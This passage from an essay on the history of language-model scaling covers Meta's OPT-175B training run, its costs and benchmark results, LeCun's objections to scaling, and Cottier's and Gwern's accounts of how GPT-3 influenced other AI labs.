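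They used 992 of NVIDIA's A100 GPUs. *OPT-175B*, a web page that collects figures on the run, infers from the team's notes that Meta rented them from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The software combined NVIDIA's Megatron code with Meta's own program for dividing a model's parameters among chips. Each GPU reached about 147 trillion operations a second. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says this was roughly 17% faster than NVIDIA's published results on similar hardware. Meta's engineers were evidently capable of the work by then.

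They still had a difficult time. Meta published the team's 114-page daily logbook, a kind of record that other labs had kept private. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based partly on the logbook, says that Meta gave the team about 1,000 GPUs for three months. A bug in the code that split layers among chips spoiled some of the early test runs. The team also stopped its first full-scale attempt and began again with different settings.

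The final run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times and to replace over 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it also restarted automatically more than 70 times, for a total of nearly two restarts a day.

Training was also unstable. The loss sometimes rose suddenly, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with smaller adjustments to the parameters. Partway through, they tried a simpler training method, but progress soon stalled and they changed back. At full speed, the computation would have taken about 33 days. The run lasted 63 days by the calendar, or 56 by Zhang's own count, so the GPUs did useful work only 52% to 59% of the time.

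*OPT-175B* gives the training compute as 4.30 × 10²³ operations, the same total that Artetxe and colleagues had calculated for GPT-3. Both numbers probably include recalculating intermediate results to save memory. Without that recalculation, OPT-175B took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, the same as GPT-3, because it had as many parameters and trained on as many tokens. Meta had therefore passed the test of using GPT-3's compute on one model, about 20 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

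### How close it came to GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, while results on the other three were erratic. On average, it performed about as well as GPT-3 without examples and somewhat worse with them. It was better at recognising hate speech and more likely to produce toxic text, perhaps because its training data included a lot of unmoderated discussion from Reddit.

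OPT-175B followed direct instructions poorly. It tended to write a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also repeated itself. Its developers thought such models were not ready for commercial use.

OPT-175B's results bear on the argument behind BlenderBot, because size had replaced some of the other ingredients but not all of them. OPT-175B had no special training in conversation, yet on one standard set of dialogues it predicted the next words almost as well as a version of BlenderBot that had such training, with a perplexity of 10.8 against 10.2. In a test of replies to unsafe remarks, however, it gave unsafe answers 57% of the time, compared with 25% for BlenderBot.

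### What it cost

Ben Cottier, who had corresponded with Irving about Gopher, estimated what each project needed. The dollar figures come from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* and cover computing but not salaries. Cottier was 90% confident in each range.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
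| All computing, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The logbook supports the estimates for OPT-175B. The team wrote that leaving its machines idle cost $2,500 an hour. At that rate, 33 days of uninterrupted work would cost about $2 million and three months about $5.4 million.

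Meta could easily afford this. Its virtual and augmented reality division lost about $10 billion in 2021, or roughly Cottier's $6 million every five hours. Even GPT-3's estimated $49 million would have been a small expense for Facebook in 2020. The company also had hardware. When Meta announced a new research cluster in January 2022, it said that the old one, built in 2017, had 22,000 V100 GPUs, the type OpenAI used for GPT-3. GPT-3's final training run would have taken about a week on that whole cluster. But other researchers were sharing those chips, and the cluster may not have suited a single job of that size.

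Expertise was a more serious obstacle. Cottier thinks a team needs at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. The BlenderBot developers were gaining that experience in 2020, but the OPT team struggled even with the better chips and software of late 2021. An attempt in the summer of 2020 would have cost several times as much and might have failed. These difficulties can explain a delay of some months, but not why Facebook waited until late 2021 to give 11 people a thousand GPUs, so a lack of will probably held Facebook back more than a lack of expertise.

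Cottier originally counted OPT-175B as the first successful replication of GPT-3. Readers objected that people who used both models found OPT much worse than its test scores suggested, and Cottier agreed that it probably should not have counted. The estimates are therefore for a model with GPT-3's size and similar scores, and one equally good in practice may cost more.

### LeCun's objections

In a Facebook post about GPT-3 in October 2020, LeCun compared trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. The aeroplanes might break altitude records, he wrote, but "going to the moon will require a completely different approach".

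Part of LeCun's argument is that text leaves out much of what people know about objects, space and cause and effect, because they learn it before they can read and seldom write it down. In a 2022 essay for the magazine Noema, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

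LeCun later put numbers on this. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry some 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

That is around 50 times the text used to train a large language model of 2024. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since people blind from birth also learn to understand the world. It also applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers now train many models on images and sound as well.

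He also objected to the way language models produce an answer, one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. Current models write out long chains of working and correct many of their own errors, so the objection is less convincing now than when it was made.

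LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sets out his alternative, which has six modules. The central one is a world model, which lets the system plan by predicting the consequences of possible actions in abstract form rather than in full detail. This design resembles the module-by-module programme that Gwern had attributed to DeepMind much more than Gopher did.

He has not changed his mind. In March 2025 he said at NVIDIA's annual conference, "I'm not so interested in LLMs anymore." That November he announced that he was leaving Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds world models.

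### LeCun's view and the company's decisions

LeCun's argument is consistent with larger language models being better and worth having. In his analogy, the aeroplanes do break altitude records. A company could accept everything he said and still want the best language model.

The decision was also not LeCun's alone. He had stopped running FAIR in 2018, when he became the company's chief AI scientist and Jérôme Pesenti took charge of its AI work. In a December 2019 interview with Wired, Pesenti said that scaling made deep learning work better on a broader range of problems, but that the cost of the biggest experiments was rising tenfold every year, which he did not think could continue. His doubt was about money and had little to do with theories of intelligence. Zhang and colleagues thank FAIR's managing directors, Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes, among others, for supporting OPT inside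 the company, but they do not name LeCun.

Meta kept scaling up its language models while LeCun was its chief scientist. In 2022 it released a public chatbot, described in ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, that had a 175-billion-parameter version. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, over 100 times as many as GPT-3.

### Gwern's reading in 2022

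In 2022 Gwern accepted that DeepMind and Google Brain had moved a long way towards scaling, but found FAIR puzzling. Its researchers were clearly capable, the company kept buying hardware, and its best audio and video work relied on scale, yet LeCun continued to scoff at scaling. Gwern concluded that the lab was grudgingly "backing their way into scaling work" because it needed results worth publishing and systems that met Mark Zuckerberg's goals. He suspected that enthusiasts there felt discouraged from proposing explicit scaling research or explaining why it mattered.

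OPT-175B fits the first part of this well. Meta started late, aimed only to match a model from 2020, and gave the team a fixed amount of time on rented chips. BlenderBot fits less well, because Facebook built the world's largest chatbot before GPT-3 created any competitive pressure, although Google had already announced Meena.

The suspicion that enthusiasts were discouraged is harder to support. Artetxe and colleagues said plainly that scaling worked and compared their models with GPT-3 throughout, and Meta published the study under its own name. But they and the OPT team justified their work by its accuracy, efficiency and the value of open research, and did not present scale as a route to general intelligence. They may have avoided that argument because of LeCun, or they may not have believed it.

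## Whether GPT-3 or outside essays moved the labs

By early 2022 DeepMind, Google, NVIDIA, Inspur and Meta had each trained a language model with roughly GPT-3's compute or more. These models were all finished after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but that doesn't prove GPT-3 prompted the labs to train them. The labs may have been following their own plans. They may have reacted to the GPT-3 paper of 28 May 2020, or to the excitement that July, when people with access to OpenAI's API began showing what the model could do. Or essays by outsiders may have persuaded them.

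These explanations lead to different expectations about when projects began, what reasons their developers gave and how large the models were.

| Possible cause | When projects would start or grow | Reasons developers would give | Likely size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier plans | Before June 2020, with no change of pace afterwards | A product or research programme of their own | Whatever the plan needed |
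| The GPT-3 paper | From June 2020 | Matching or improving on OpenAI's results | Close to GPT-3 |
| Publicity about the API | From late July 2020 | A rival has a product that we lack | Close to GPT-3 |
| Outside essays | From June 2020 at the earliest, and mostly from August | Scale is the route to general intelligence | Far larger than GPT-3 |

An early start date can rule out the GPT-3 demonstrations and the outside essays as causes of a project, but a later date is little help. OpenAI published no blog post with the paper, and Gwern recalls that it met "no fanfare and much scoffing". According to Cottier, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July, and reached the peak in the week of 19–25 July. The most popular tweets about GPT-3 showed it writing working software. Jones posted his essay on 27 July, and Gwern's comment about the labs followed. A project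 that began that August could have been a response to the paper, the demonstrations or the essays.

The search data may indicate where the publicity had most effect. As a share of all searches, interest was highest in China, with South Korea second and the United States only seventeenth. The Chinese figure means little, because China blocks Google and its remaining users there are an unusual group. Naver, a South Korean company, was the first after OpenAI to announce a dense language model on GPT-3's scale, HyperCLOVA, in May 2021.

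The size of the models is a better clue to what influenced the labs. *The Scaling Hypothesis* dismissed a model ten times larger than GPT-3 as too modest and suggested one 100 to 1,000 times larger. Up to January 2022, the dense models that labs built on GPT-3's scale and documented well enough to measure took between 0.85 and 2.7 times its compute. Gopher and OPT-175B were also trained on the same number of tokens as GPT-3, 300 billion. These are much like the models labs would have built if they had read OpenAI's paper and wanted to match GPT-3. If they had taken the essay's advice, they would probably have aimed for larger ones.

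The reasons developers gave also point mostly to OpenAI, and no developer mentioned an outside essay. Meta and the Chinese teams named GPT-3 as an example to follow or a rival. The evidence for DeepMind is mixed, because Irving said its work had started before GPT-3 but that GPT-3 gave it a push.

### Cottier's study of how GPT-3 spread

Cottier made the most detailed attempt to measure GPT-3's effect on other labs, in a study that the research organisation Rethink Priorities published in late 2022. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, predicted text one token at a time, and took at least 10²³ operations to train. His nine case studies covered GPT-3 and eight similar models, among them Gopher, OPT-175B, BLOOM and PanGu-α. Two of the nine, including EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, were clearly worse than GPT-3, but he found them interesting for other reasons.

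For each model he recorded the date, training compute, cost, team size and performance. Many entries are his best guesses. He also corresponded with people who had worked on language models, including Irving, Sid Black of EleutherAI and Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with BERT.

Cottier wanted to know whether labs had copied GPT-3, altered it, or come up with the same thing independently. Besides GPT-3, he counted nine GPT-3-like models built before OPT-175B. He classed all nine as variations on existing methods. Some were bigger, some worked in another language, and Chinchilla used a better training recipe. He thought labs preferred variations because a plain copy would attract less attention.

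He doubted that independent discovery played much part, mainly because a year passed between GPT-3 and HyperCLOVA. A project of this kind takes well under a year, so the later projects had probably begun after GPT-3. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published its scaling laws and GPT-3, another lab would have taken six months to arrive at one or the other, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

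Another lab might have had a similar model in May 2020 and held it back to avoid looking like it came second. Cottier thought this less than 50% likely, because such a lab would probably have added something new and published within six months, and nobody did. This argument is weak on its own, since DeepMind kept Gopher quiet for twelve months after training it. Turc's testimony is more useful. She told Cottier that labs like Google "clearly had the resources to do it even before OpenAI", but she wasn't sure it would have been a priority.

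Cottier found that compute was the biggest obstacle for most groups, followed by expertise. He estimated that computing for a typical project cost 16 times as much as salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81. EleutherAI wanted to reproduce GPT-3 but lacked the chips. Black estimated a 40–50% chance that his team had the necessary talent. Cottier thought this was too confident, but still gave the team a better than 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough compute.

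Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and computing power, so Rethink Priorities concludes that they mainly lacked an understanding of how useful large language models were and how predictably performance improved with size. Cottier also thought that OpenAI built such a model before Google probably mainly because it was willing to spend the money.

Cottier agrees with Gwern that the obstacle was what people knew or believed, but Gwern was describing a theory of intelligence, while Cottier was describing practical knowledge of what a particular investment would bring. A lab could learn from GPT-3 that large language models were worth the money without changing its mind about what general intelligence requires. Cottier's explanation fits DeepMind better than Gwern's does, since DeepMind trained Gopher and continued to call language models one ingredient of intelligence.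 It fits Google less well, because at least some of Google's researchers already had much of this knowledge by January 2020, having seen Meena's conversation improve steadily as its loss fell.

Rethink Priorities also ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that sped up development, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. But Cottier was very uncertain whether the publicity had changed decisions at the leading labs.

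### How the 11-month estimate works

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He reached this figure by combining three separate estimates.

For the first, he removed GPT-3 and all later models from an Epoch AI chart of AI training compute, then used a straight edge to extend the trend lines until they reached GPT-3's compute. The answer depends heavily on which models the line is fitted to, so he took five readings and weighted them.

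| Models used for the trend | When it reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent large-scale era | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All models, recent large-scale era | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |
| All models, whole deep learning era | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large models only | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |

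The weighted average is

(0.4 × 17) + (0.2 × 9) + (0.1 × 75) + (0.2 × 33) + (0.1 × 22) ≈ 25 months.

But those lines describe average models, and the most expensive ones often use about ten times as much compute as the average. Google's Meena was that far above the language trend in January 2020. Cottier therefore based his second estimate on when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was late July 2020, only two months after GPT-3.

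The third estimate came from an unnamed researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab. The researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs towards scaling about a year earlier than otherwise, but added that it was "a bit hard to know for sure". Cottier took this as 12 months.

He gave the three estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

(0.3 × 25) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 12) ≈ 11 months.

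The result depends mostly on the weights, which Cottier chose by judgement. Two of the three estimates, 25 months and 2 months, fall outside the final interval of 5 to 17 months, and the 2-month estimate comes from the method he trusted most. The 75-month reading, which he described as noisy, adds more than two months to the final estimate of eleven despite its small weight.

The interval is also too narrow. Cottier put 10 months either side of each estimate, which is one standard deviation of the trend readings without the 75-month one. In a normal distribution, one standard deviation either side covers about 68% of cases, not 90%. If the three errors are independent, combining them gives

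√[(0.3 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)²] ≈ 6 months

either way, which accounts for the range of 5 to 17. But the first two estimates use the same data, so their errors are not independent. Cottier acknowledged this and said the interval should probably be wider. If all three errors moved together, it would run from 1 to 21 months even before correcting the standard deviation.

The researcher's remark makes Cottier's reasoning partly circular. Cottier was trying to find out when people had expected a model like GPT-3, but the researcher was talking about how much GPT-3 had sped up other labs. Cottier then used the 11-month figure, which drew partly on that remark, to estimate the same effect. He gave the remark little weight, though, and was open about what the researcher had and hadn't said.

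### From an early arrival to a six-month effect

Cottier ultimately estimated that GPT-3 hastened language-model scaling at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He used 11 months only as a starting point, because a model can arrive early without changing what anyone else does.

He lowered the figure partly because of Turc's answer when he asked whether GPT-3's size and abilities had surprised leading researchers. She said it was impressive as engineering but not surprising. He also thought the compute trends didn't reflect the growing interest in large language models since the first GPT and BERT in 2018. The researcher's remark about a year and Irving's remark about a push counted against lowering it. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about the two labs' plans at the time.

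DeepMind began training Gopher in November 2020. Under the estimate, it might have begun in December 2020, in the spring of 2021 or as late as the spring of 2022 without GPT-3. If the earliest date is right, GPT-3 made almost no difference, but if the latest is right, it accounts for most of DeepMind's early progress on large language models.

The estimate also treats Google and DeepMind together, though the evidence for each differs. DeepMind's testimony comes from someone who worked on the project. For Google, Cottier had the opinion of a former engineer, who could say that the company had the means but not what its managers intended. Google had already used over a third of GPT-3's compute on Meena, so the amount OpenAI spent can't have greatly surprised it. Google may have learned more from seeing that the result was a general model that could pick up tasks from a few examples.

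GPT-3 probably sped up both labs, but the figure of six months is an informed guess. Cottier could not tell whether the cause was the paper, the later publicity or news that reached the labs before publication. News could have spread early because people move between labs and talk to one another, and he believed OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 months before announcing it. He did not estimate the effect of outside essays.

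### Jones's forecast and retraction

On 27 July 2020 Jones predicted in a LessWrong post that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". The technology news site Slashdot reprinted the opening of the post the next day.

A training run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would have taken about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It would have cost $500 million based on Gwern's figure of $5 million for GPT-3, or $1.2 billion based on Cottier's later estimate of $12 million. Large technology companies could afford this, but only with approval from senior executives.

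Nine months later a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project anywhere near that size. There were models with many more parameters, including one from Google, but they used much less compute. Jones agreed. He now found his post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more precise predictions. He still saw a substantial chance of something ten times as large within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely in that time.

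Even the smaller forecast was slightly too high if it refers to compute. In January 2022, eighteen months after the original post, the largest dense model announced with enough detail to measure was Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. PaLM reached eight times GPT-3's compute in April. Meta passed a hundred times only in 2024, with Llama 3.1.

Jones thought he had gone wrong by assuming that others would react to GPT-3 as he had. It had changed his mind so much that he dropped everything to work on AI safety, but he later wrote that he knew of nobody else who had done the same, even among people who seemed primed for it. He still believed that companies could run vastly larger projects, but found that persuading the people who controlled the money was "apparently much harder than I thought". He added that he was not unhappy about this.

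There may also have been practical reasons, since a company cannot buy, install and connect a hundred times as many chips in a few months. In May 2022, Gwern still expected the new chips in which Google, DeepMind and Facebook had been investing heavily to come into use over the next two years. Some labs may therefore have increased their budgets well before the spending produced any models.

The LessWrong post *Is the scaling race finally on*, from spring 2022, offers another explanation. A year earlier, its writer had drafted a long article about a coming phase of massive scaling, but "nothing much happened." Labs reproduced GPT-3 repeatedly but did not go far beyond its parameter count. The writer thought DeepMind's Chinchilla results explained this by showing that labs should use more training text rather than just more parameters, and suspected that OpenAI had worked this out earlier.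 This could explain why OpenAI stopped building bigger networks, but not why nobody used much more compute, since the same results made extra compute a better investment.

GPT-3 did raise budgets, though by much less than Jones feared. Google used a third of GPT-3's compute for Meena, slightly more than GPT-3's for LaMDA, and eight times GPT-3's for PaLM. That is a large increase in a little over two years, but it came in stages and began before GPT-3. OpenAI had by then shown rival executives a working model that outside developers were paying to use. If that could not persuade them to spend a hundred times more, an essay describing the same model is unlikely to have had a stronger effect.

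### Gwern's view in 2022

In another comment under Jones's post in 2022, Gwern wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had both "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020" and that each now had several enthusiasts for it. He thought DeepMind had changed fairly quickly, judging by when Gopher seemed to have started, and Google Brain perhaps more slowly, despite Jeff Dean's long-standing enthusiasm. He wasn't sure that either lab was completely converted. He now suspected that management was the bigger problem, because neither lab seemed able to release products and their researchers kept leaving for start-ups.

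He added that he had not really expected anything else, given how many good results had followed GPT-3. This is hard to reconcile with his description of the two labs as "hidebound" in the same thread two years earlier. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also says that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophies because of GPT-3. He later said that both labs had changed course within two years.

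Gwern attributed the change to results and claimed no credit for it. In his May 2022 essay, he described how researchers who had called GPT-3 disappointing were saying half a year later that it had been obvious all along. People who revise their memories like this are unreliable sources on what persuaded them, which makes it hard to trace the influence of a paper or an essay.

In 2020 Gwern asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one the Soviet satellite gave America in 1957. He later decided that the real Sputnik moment was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In notes added to his May 2022 essay, he says that ChatGPT "panicked all the giants" and that Pichai responded by merging Google Brain with DeepMind and ordering them to build a competitor. He calls his failure to foresee this his most important wrong prediction. He had expected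 the big companies to remain too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models.

Google reorganised its research within about half a year of ChatGPT's release, but there is no evidence that it responded as drastically to GPT-3 in 2020. Both times OpenAI had shown what a large language model could do, but ChatGPT reached the general public and threatened Google's main business.

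### People who say an essay changed them

The clearest testimony to Gwern's influence comes from Sholto Douglas, a former management consultant who went on to work on Google's language models. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had studied robotics, failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted, and done his own research from ten at night until two in the morning and at weekends. Then he read *The Scaling Hypothesis*, "got completely scaling-pilled", and decided that the way to solve robotics was to scale up models that handle several kinds of data.

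Google gave Douglas free computing time through a programme for outside researchers. James Bradbury, then an engineer at Google, noticed Douglas's questions online about training large models efficiently and got in touch. Google hired Douglas partly as an experiment in pairing a very enthusiastic newcomer with some of its best engineers. He later worked on training and running Google's models and advised the teams that design its chips.

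The essay therefore helped bring a capable engineer to Google by changing what he wanted to work on before he joined. When his story begins, the company was already offering chips to people who wanted to train large models. He doesn't say that Gwern persuaded anyone deciding Google's budget in 2020 or 2021.

Another participant in the July 2020 thread told Gwern that "AI anxiety" first appeared in their diary on 3 June, next to a link to Gwern's May newsletter. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from a dated entry rather than memory, but it too concerns one person's thoughts about AI.

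Jones's career change began with GPT-3. He then wrote a paper on scaling laws in board games, which needed few resources. According to Douglas on the Dwarkesh Podcast, both OpenAI and Anthropic were very keen to hire him as soon as it came out, and he went to Anthropic. Both companies were already committed to scaling, and they were impressed by a research paper rather than an essay.

In the introduction to *Gwern Branwen*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel says that Gwern has deeply influenced the people who are building general AI. Patel knows many of those people, so his claim is some evidence, but introductions usually praise the guest, and he does not connect the influence to a particular decision.

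*Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) describes a different kind of conversion. Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher at Oxford, had spent months designing specialised networks by hand. In early 2021, a simple system beat his approach because its developers had used far more compute to train it. He writes that he already knew the literature, but compares this to understanding how a steamroller works before being flattened by one. He spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock and came out believing in scale.

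Albanie discovered only afterwards the 1976 essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec that he now admires, which argued that AI was held back mainly by a lack of computing power. He thinks engineers have to see compute win in a field they know well before they believe in it, and that hearing others discuss it is not enough. He believes many senior engineers had that experience only in 2025. He is generalising from his own case and his colleagues', and Douglas is a counterexample. But if he is right about most researchers, GPT-3 could convince language specialists who would not have been convinced by an essay about it.

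All of this testimony is about careers. No account by the labs, their staff or their biographers traces a decision to train a large model in 2020 or 2021 to Gwern, Jones or any other outside essayist. An essay can change a career by persuading one reader, who may then take years to reach a lab and longer to gain any authority there. To change a lab's budget, it has to persuade several executives, or someone they trust, before they allocate the chips.

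### Influence that leaves no record

The lack of such an account does not prove that outside essays had no influence. An engineer who wants a thousand chips for two months needs an argument that managers can follow. *The Scaling Hypothesis* explained the curves, compared the cost with that of ordinary scientific projects, and warned that a smaller rival was about to win. An engineer could repeat this argument in a meeting without mentioning an anonymous blogger, and perhaps without remembering where it came from. Papers would not record the exchange, and companies seldom publish minutes of budget meetings.

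Douglas's account of Google makes this more plausible. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that much useful work there stalls because one team will not do what another needs. When he thinks something should happen, he argues for it at higher and higher levels until it does, and knowing senior people, including Sergey Brin, has helped him. In such a company, a few persistent believers could redirect a lot of computing power. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that neural networks had needed data, compute and "conviction" that the combination would work, and essays are good at spreading conviction.

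Insiders in 2020 had better arguments for scaling than outside essays did. They had Shazeer's 2018 slides, OpenAI's scaling laws and Google's own results from Meena, and DeepMind had Irving on staff. A Google engineer who needed to persuade a manager that summer could point to GPT-3 itself. An essay would have added little except a theory about why Google had not built it first.

The lack of records is also what one would expect if the essays had no effect on budgets. The best test for hidden influence is the size of the models. If Gwern's argument had persuaded the people who controlled the money, at least one lab should have tried to build a model far larger than GPT-3. People who were persuaded may have asked for a hundredfold increase and received only enough chips to match OpenAI, but that would mean the essay had failed to persuade those who set the budgets.

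Budget arguments sometimes become public, as Kevin Scott's email about investing in OpenAI did. Scott based his case mainly on Google's infrastructure and products. He wrote the email a year before Gwern's essay, so it isn't evidence of whether Microsoft's leaders would have listened to Gwern.
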